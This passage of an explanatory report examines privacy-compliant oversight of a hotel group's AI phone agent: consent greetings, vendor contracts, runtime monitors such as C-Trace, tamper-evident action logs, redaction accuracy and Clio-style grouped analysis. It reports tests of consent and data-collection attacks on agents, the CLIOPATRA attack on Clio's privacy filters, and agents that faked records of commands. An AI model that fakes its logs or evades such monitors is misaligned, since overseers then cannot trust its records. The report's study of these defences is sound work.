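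OpenAI's lead depends on whether its safety notice or its privacy policy governs. In the safety notice, from April 2026, OpenAI says it contacts the police when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its privacy policy, updated in September, allows much broader sharing with governments, including to protect property or when OpenAI decides that a user has broken its rules. The evaluators first treated the privacy policy as decisive, then agreed to give priority to documents specifically about referrals. Otherwise, no company would have counted as restricting referrals to cases of serious physical danger.

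Anthropic's policy covers serious harm to people or property, and its consumer terms let it report users "at our sole discretion". Google's policy allows sharing to protect the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public. These grounds are broader than the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. If the Act covers a chatbot, a company that reports a threat to burn down an empty warehouse would need another exception, such as consent through its terms.

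The study is useful for learning what companies have promised, but not what they do, because the researchers had no access to individual referrals. They also wrote both the criteria and the instructions for applying them. They call for advance disclosure, but a would-be attacker can read the published factors and avoid mentioning them. They answer that companies should publish the facts that decide a referral, such as a target or a weapon, but not how their software detects them.

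Imminence is the hardest criterion to apply. OpenAI said it hadn't reported the Tumbler Ridge account because it found no credible and imminent plan. It now says it may refer a case even if the user never states a target, method or time. In a February 2026 letter to a Canadian minister, it also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. More flexible criteria may prevent some attacks, but they will also send police to people who were joking, writing fiction or venting. The researchers would waive the imminence requirement only when a person has confirmed concrete preparations, an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out.

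### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a provider's promise to delete chats. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, worried that it was deleting conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI therefore had to keep even chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

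The users were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had nothing to do with the newspapers. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments. For European users, OpenAI also needed a legal ground under the GDPR, because a US court order doesn't count as one.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended, as of September 26, OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs. OpenAI could return to its usual deletion schedule, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

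The preservation order did not affect API customers with Zero Data Retention, because OpenAI had no logs of their content to preserve. But if a hotel group's agent used the ordinary API, its guests' words could have stayed on OpenAI's servers for months, whatever the group had promised in its privacy notice.

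## Designing oversight that complies

In the hotel group's original system, an outside vendor scores every call and may reuse it, transcripts stay on file for 90 days, and callers may not know about any of this. The group can fix most of these problems, but nearly every fix makes the monitoring a little less effective. No court appears to have ruled on any of these designs as a way to oversee AI agents, so any claim about their legal effects is a prediction.

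### A greeting that callers can refuse

The cheapest change is a better greeting. Judy Galanter is suing Cresta even though she heard a notice about quality monitoring, because it didn't mention an outside AI company. Fisher Phillips advises businesses to state explicitly that third parties may access and analyze the conversation. The hotel group's agent could say:

> "Hello, I'm the hotel's AI assistant, run by Company A. If you agree, we'll record this call, and software from Company B will check my answers for mistakes and safety problems. Neither company may use your call for its own purposes. Press 1 to agree, or press 2 to speak to a receptionist without being recorded."

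This notice takes about 22 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. It tells callers that they are talking to an AI, as European law requires, and names both companies, so a guest can't easily claim she thought only the hotel was listening. The promise about the companies' own purposes has to be true, so the group needs the right contracts before it uses the notice.

Recording should start only after the caller presses 1 to consent. A spoken "yes" is slightly riskier because a speech recognizer, often another company's, has to process it before the caller has agreed. Washington State requires the recording to include the notice, so the agent should briefly repeat it once recording begins. ZwillGen suggests that a company whose product depends on other people's consent should either obtain that consent itself or make the product unusable without it. The agent vendor could therefore disable recording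 until the caller presses 1.

Callers who press 2 to refuse monitoring need a real alternative, but it can't be the same agent without monitoring, because dishonest callers would choose it. A receptionist should take these calls. At night, a restricted agent could answer questions and make new bookings without access to existing reservations. If one caller in 20 refuses, receptionists will answer 500 of the group's 10,000 monthly calls, and nobody will have a transcript if one goes wrong.

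Consent can also change during a call. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) recommends procedures for people who join late, object or withdraw their consent. For the hotel group, that means repeating the notice when a second guest joins and stopping the recording when anyone asks. Some risk will remain, because the agent may not detect that a guest has switched to speakerphone.

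The longer privacy notice, which the agent can send by text message, should give each purpose and its retention period together. According to ZwillGen, the plaintiffs complained that Otter's users had to combine two passages of its policy to learn that it could keep conversations indefinitely. One passage allowed Otter to keep data for as long as its purposes required, and the other listed AI training as a purpose.

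BIPA requires a separate written release before anyone makes a voiceprint, so a caller pressing 1 isn't enough. The simplest way to comply is not to measure callers' voices.

### What to put in the vendor's contract

The contract should let the scoring vendor use the calls only to score them for the hotel group. It should explicitly rule out training, product development and pooling with other clients' calls, because a vendor may regard all three as part of its service. The vendor's own suppliers need the same restrictions, and everyone needs a deletion deadline. Fisher Phillips also recommends checking whether the vendor's policies reserve a right to "improve services", even if only for future use.

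These terms protect the hotel group as well as its guests. Bloomberg Government warns that a vendor's right to mine the data can make its customer liable too, and that keeping such rights may increase what a company has to hand over in a lawsuit. But the terms also prevent the vendor from using an incident at one hotel to protect another, except through written descriptions that leave out callers' words. The vendor also can't study real calls to find out why its scores are wrong, so the group will have to invent examples for it.

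A vendor's promise not to reuse calls may not satisfy a judge who applies the capability test, because the vendor could still break that promise. Making reuse technically impossible is a stronger answer. Encrypting the stored files isn't enough if the vendor holds the key, and a vendor that scores transcripts on its own servers has to decrypt them. The group therefore needs to move the scoring off the vendor's servers.

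### Running the monitor on the hotel group's servers

The group could license the vendor's scoring software and run it on servers the group controls, behind a firewall that stops the software from sending calls out. The vendor would then be much more like the seller of the tape recorder in Rogers v. Ulrich than like a listener on an extension phone. This greatly reduces the risk under § 631 and avoids sending German callers' words to another company for scoring.

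The group takes on more work in return. Its staff must install updates, and the vendor can't look at live calls to fix a fault. An intruder who breaks into the group's network might reach both the agent and its monitor. Some legal risk remains, because the agent vendor, the speech recognition supplier and the model provider still process the calls. If the group rents its servers from a cloud company, a plaintiff could make the capability argument about that company.

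Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, tested a monitor that runs alongside an agent and can stop it before it acts. Their system, C-Trace, labels each message and action with the types of personal data it contains and the purpose it serves. It then applies four rules based on the GDPR:

- The agent needs recorded consent before it uses data for a purpose that depends on consent.
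- It may use data only for purposes that the business has declared.
- Each action may involve only the types of data that its purpose requires.
- After a person asks for deletion, the agent may not disclose that person's data.

Suppose a caller says, "I agreed to marketing e-mails yesterday, so just sign me up." C-Trace looks for a consent that the business's own system recorded, and blocks the e-mail if it finds none. A filter that checks one message at a time can't catch an unsupported claim like this, because the message itself contains nothing suspicious.

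The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents, which handled shopping, airline service, medical records and bank onboarding. All four ran on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and were configured not to refuse requests, so that only the monitor could stop an attack. Each agent faced 400 attack conversations and 100 harmless ones. Without a monitor, some types of attack always succeeded. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used tool for finding personal data, stopped many attempts to collect too much data but let through 98% of the consent attacks on the shopping agent.

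When given perfect labels for the data in each message, C-Trace stopped every attack and raised no false alarms. Because the labels were perfect, this result mainly shows that the rules work as written. C-Trace added about two millionths of a second per event.

The results with imperfect labels are more useful. When the monitor missed 10% of the labels, up to 12% of otherwise successful attacks got through, and when it missed half, up to 60% did. When it instead added wrong labels at a 10% rate, it raised false alarms in up to 16% of harmless conversations. The rules are also open to interpretation. When the researchers gave gpt-4o-mini, the model that ran the agents, the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge the violations, it agreed with them 88% of the time overall but only 71% of the time on consent.

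At a 16% false alarm rate, the hotel group would get about 1,600 false alarms a month. If the agent reveals a room number once in 5,000 calls, there would be two real cases that month. The 16% rate is the worst of the four results, however, and the bank agent had no false alarms at the same noise level. C-Trace checks only how an agent handles personal data, so the group would need other software to catch wrong prices and dangerous advice. The monitor's audit log also needs a deletion date, since it records even the events that the monitor blocks.

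### Scoring calls without storing them

The group could go further by scoring each call while it happens and keeping only the score. There would then be no transcript to leak, hand over in a lawsuit or keep for too long. The group would still need the greeting, because § 632 covers eavesdropping as well as recording. An outside vendor would still face claims under § 631 for reading the call in transit, so scoring without storage works best on the group's own servers.

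The drawback is that nobody can check the score afterward. If the software flags the agent's advice as dangerous, the group won't know what the advice was or whether the flag was correct.

*One Size Fits All?* (2025), a paper on detecting phone scams, describes two compromises. In the first, software replaces personal details with labels such as "name" or "phone number" and analyzes the rest of the transcript. In the second, it keeps only a count of the personal details in each utterance. For "I'm Anna Weber, and my number is 555-0142", it would record one name and one phone number.

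Counts like these could show that the agent read out a phone number when it had no reason to, but not whether its advice was good. The hotel group should therefore use this method only for narrow checks, such as whether the agent repeated a card number.

### Recording what the agent did

A log of the agent's actions contains much less of what callers said than a transcript does. But after an incident, a guest or a regulator may suspect the hotel group of editing the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a design for a log that reveals tampering.

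For each action, the recorder logs what the agent proposed, which safety rules applied, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed as a result. It also logs the documents the agent used, the software versions and any other agent that delegated the task. By design, it omits the model's written reasoning, partly because that reasoning can contain private information and model providers may forbid logging it.

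The recorder then computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the entry. Every entry includes the previous entry's hash. After a fixed number of entries, such as 100, the recorder combines their hashes into one value, M, and links it to the earlier batches:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, t is the batch number and ‖ joins two values end to end. If someone changes an entry in batch 3, R₃ changes, and so does the value for every later batch. The recorder can publish these values on a public blockchain without publishing the entries. Anyone with an original entry and its proof can then check the entry against the published value.

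In a simulated log of 10,000 events, the researchers edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions and created rival versions of the log. The full system detected every attempt with no false alarms. A version that linked entries without batching them failed to detect when the last entry was edited or deleted, because no later entry contained its hash. Recording took about 48 millionths of a second per event. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30.

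The structured log was also easier to search than an ordinary one. A text search for safety checks in a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured log returned only the relevant entry. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic data. The researchers used real agents' records only to measure speed, and those records contained 38 events.

The hotel group probably doesn't need the blockchain. For internal audits, the researchers consider it enough to link the entries and keep them on storage that nobody can overwrite. Publication on the blockchain becomes useful if the group and its agent vendor may later dispute what the agent did and haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper.

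An action log still contains personal data under the GDPR. For example, if an agent cancels Anna Weber's booking, the log has an entry about her. The recorder therefore encrypts the contents and gives each event its own key, so an investigator who needs three events out of a thousand can receive just those three keys. But a court that obtained a batch key, which unlocks a whole batch of events, could read everything in that batch.

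Deletion is awkward for the same reason. To erase one guest's entry, the group has to destroy or replace the batch key, because anyone holding it could recreate the key to her entry. The researchers leave open whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR.

The log also can't include actions that bypassed the recorder, and nobody can trust entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine. It may show that the agent revealed a room number without showing what the caller said to persuade it. Still, the log would make it harder to fake records of commands, as agents did in the Hugging Face investigation, because separate software records what actually ran.

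### Separate channels instead of voiceprints

The group can usually avoid measuring voices by recording the caller and the agent on separate audio channels. The channel then shows whether speech came from the guest's end, which removes the main reason for using speaker embeddings and most of the risk under BIPA.

Separate channels can't distinguish two people who share a phone. If a husband changes the booking his wife has just made, the transcript will label both requests "guest". That matters little for checking the agent's answers, and a reviewer can often tell from the words who is speaking. The group should confirm that the vendor has switched off voice-based speaker separation, because software may run it by default even when the channels are separate.

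### How much redaction misses

Redaction software replaces personal details with labels before anyone stores or shares a transcript. It reduces the harm from a leak and helps with the GDPR's restrictions on health data. It doesn't help much against a claim under § 632, however, because the conversation has already been recorded without consent.

Redaction error rates depend heavily on the text. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés. Pattern matching, which looks for formats such as phone numbers, caught 88.9% of the personal details. It missed every reference's name because names have no fixed format. The three designs that added a language-processing model caught every detail, and the fastest took about 13 milliseconds per résumé. But the résumés all had the same layout, and the applicants' names were drawn from only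 ten first names and ten surnames.

Realistic documents are much harder to redact. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents, using a score that penalizes both missed details and unnecessary redactions. The most advanced models, working with software tools, averaged 0.71 out of 1, and OpenAI's specialized Privacy Filter scored 0.58.

People don't always agree on what to redact either. When the researchers asked 85 people to redact documents, they agreed with the benchmark on 89.4% of the details that should always be redacted, but on only 47.7% of those that depend on context. A guest's remark that she is in town for a funeral probably belongs in the second group.

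The results for conversations look better. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of personal details on invented conversations in 11 languages, including customer support calls. It scored about 95 out of 100 in English and 94 in German on a measure that combines the share of details it found with the share of its detections that were correct. But the measure gave credit for partial matches, so finding half of a name could count.

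Real calls add transcription errors, and a redactor may not recognize a name that the transcript has garbled. *Auto Review* (2025) used 9,456 calls about health insurance benefits. Speech recognition got names and reference numbers wrong more often than most other items, and reviewers corrected 10% to 13% of the values that the software extracted. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (2026) describes a system that removes personal details from speech as it arrives. One small detector found only about 59% of those details, though the researchers had barely tuned it and present their results as a lower bound.

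*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes Trustera, which removes personal details from call-center audio during the conversation. But redaction systems in everyday use miss some details. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that a company's Presidio-based redaction had missed 159 names in tutoring transcripts. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of software that hides race from prosecutors, 3.3% of case narratives still contained a name, a physical description or an explicit reference to race after redaction.

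None of these figures measures errors on hotel calls, so the group should test its redactor on its own calls. If the redactor missed 5% of personal details and the average call contained four, 10,000 calls would leave 2,000 details in the transcripts. The group should therefore protect redacted transcripts as personal data.

Removing too much is also a problem. The tutoring company's redactor deleted harmless text as well as names. A hotel redactor that mistakes "$240" or "June 14" for a personal detail would delete details the monitor has to check.

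Consistent labels preserve more of the meaning. Yashwant and colleagues gave each distinct name its own number, so a monitor could still see that the agent told Person 1 Person 2's room number. But their method gives a full name and a first name different numbers even when they belong to the same person.

### When deletion destroys evidence

Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less data can leave logs too coarse to trace an incident. This could happen with the caller who pretends to be a police officer. Under the labeling scheme in DialogPII, "Sergeant Green" and a speaker's profession are both personal details, so a redactor that followed the scheme would remove the words that fooled the agent.

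Some evidence does survive redaction. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a method for tracing which of several AI agents wrote each part of a text. The method worked almost as well after software replaced names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers, with small drops in two of nine arrangements of agents. This answers only part of the objection, because the method identifies the agent that wrote a passage but can't recover what a caller said to that agent.

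A better approach is to keep the original briefly under tighter control. The hotel group could encrypt each full transcript and delete it after seven days, while monitors and reviewers work from a redacted copy kept for 30 days. If the monitor flags a call, a guest complains or the group expects a lawsuit, it would keep the original until the matter ends. These periods are examples, and the group would have to justify them under the GDPR. These measures reduce the harm from leaks and the risk of keeping data too long, but they don't make an unlawful recording lawful.

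A hold preserves evidence only if someone notices the problem before the original is deleted. If the hotel's monitor missed an attack and nobody complained within a week, the caller's exact words would be gone. The group has to accept some loss unless it keeps every original for longer.

If the group automatically held the transcript of every flagged call, a 16% false alarm rate would mean keeping about 1,600 harmless callers' transcripts each month. Somebody should review each alert within a few days and lift the hold if nothing went wrong.

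Booking mistakes need different treatment, because a guest may discover one only when she arrives months later. The group could keep the action log, which shows the dates the agent booked, until 30 days after her stay. It could also send her a written confirmation right after the call, so that she can correct the dates while the transcript still exists.

Keeping redacted transcripts forever isn't a safe way to preserve evidence either. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data.

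### Reviewing a sample of calls

People should review the most serious alerts, as Sidhu and colleagues recommend, and a random sample of calls that the monitor passed. The sample gives a good estimate of how often the monitor misses common failures, but it is unlikely to catch rare ones.

Suppose reviewers read 300 passed calls and find no failures. If 1% of passed calls contained a failure, the chance of this happening would be:

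0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

The group could then be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in 5,000, reviewers would have to read about 15,000 calls without finding a failure, which is more than the group receives in a month.

Reading 300 calls instead of thousands exposes fewer guests' conversations to strangers, which helps the group show that its monitoring is proportionate under the GDPR. Reviewers can start with the redacted version and open the original only if they need it. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend limiting access by role and recording who opens each log. These controls make misuse easier to detect, but a reviewer may still learn something private about a guest.

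### Clio and grouped analysis

A deployer may also want to identify common problems without reading individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) introduced a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns in millions of conversations with its chatbot, Claude.

An AI model first summarizes an aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Another model writes a short description of each remaining group, and a final model checks the description for private information. Anthropic's staff see the descriptions instead of the conversations.

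Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic's appendix, staff reviewed every group description before sharing it, and the pilot excluded business and API customers, so it would not have included a hotel's calls.

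The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The outside teams practiced on a public set of conversations that they could check, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's privacy protections by attacking a local copy of the system. They inserted manipulated conversations designed to make Clio's descriptions reveal what a synthetic patient had told the chatbot. Knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. The AI privacy check missed major leaks. The attack worked less often when the system analyzed more conversations.

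Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack would be, and described possible defenses, such as better filtering and restricted access. Imperial College London later audited the pilot data, and Anthropic reported that the testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outside researchers, or people they know, as possible attackers. They want mathematical privacy guarantees rather than more layers of filtering.

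This attack depends on seeing the descriptions, so the hotel group could reduce the danger by keeping them internal. The hotel group's size is a bigger limitation. If the software discards groups of fewer than 50 calls, and the agent reveals a room number twice a month, it would take 25 months to collect enough cases to report. Grouped analysis could show that guests often misunderstand the parking fee, but it can't replace a monitor that checks each call. It also reduces how much people read, but software still reads everything, so callers still need notice.

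### The redesigned hotel system

The group can combine these designs by blocking dangerous actions during the call and scoring the rest overnight on its own servers.

| Part of the system | New design | Legal risk reduced | Oversight lost | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Names the AI, both companies and the purpose; recording starts after the caller presses 1 | All-party consent laws; § 201 in Germany | Records of callers who refuse | Someone joins without hearing the notice |
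| Refusal | Receptionist, or a restricted agent at night; no recording | Claims that callers had no choice | Transcripts of those calls | A caller tricks the receptionist |
| Contracts | No training, pooling or other use by any vendor | § 631; GDPR | Lessons from other clients' calls | A vendor breaks its promise |
| Live check | The group's own software blocks forbidden actions | GDPR, if the agent misuses data | Some valid requests, because of false alarms | Mislabeled data gets through |
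| Scoring | Overnight, on the group's servers, from redacted text | § 631; GDPR transfer rules | Immediate warning of other errors | Agent vendor and its suppliers still process calls |
| Speakers | Separate audio channels; no voice measurements | BIPA | Ability to tell apart people sharing a phone | A vendor leaves voice measurement on |
| Transcripts | Encrypted original for 7 days, redacted copy for 30; longer holds for flagged calls | GDPR limits on storage and health data | Exact words from incidents found late | Redactor misses personal details |
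| Action log | Tamper-evident; kept until 30 days after the stay | GDPR, by replacing older transcripts | The caller's side of the conversation | Unrecorded actions; doubts about erasure |
| Human review | Serious alerts plus 300 random calls a month | GDPR, by limiting who reads calls | Rare failures that the monitor misses | Reviewers see private details |
| Trends | Grouped analysis for internal use only | GDPR, by limiting who reads calls | Problems too rare to form a group | Descriptions reveal a guest's details |
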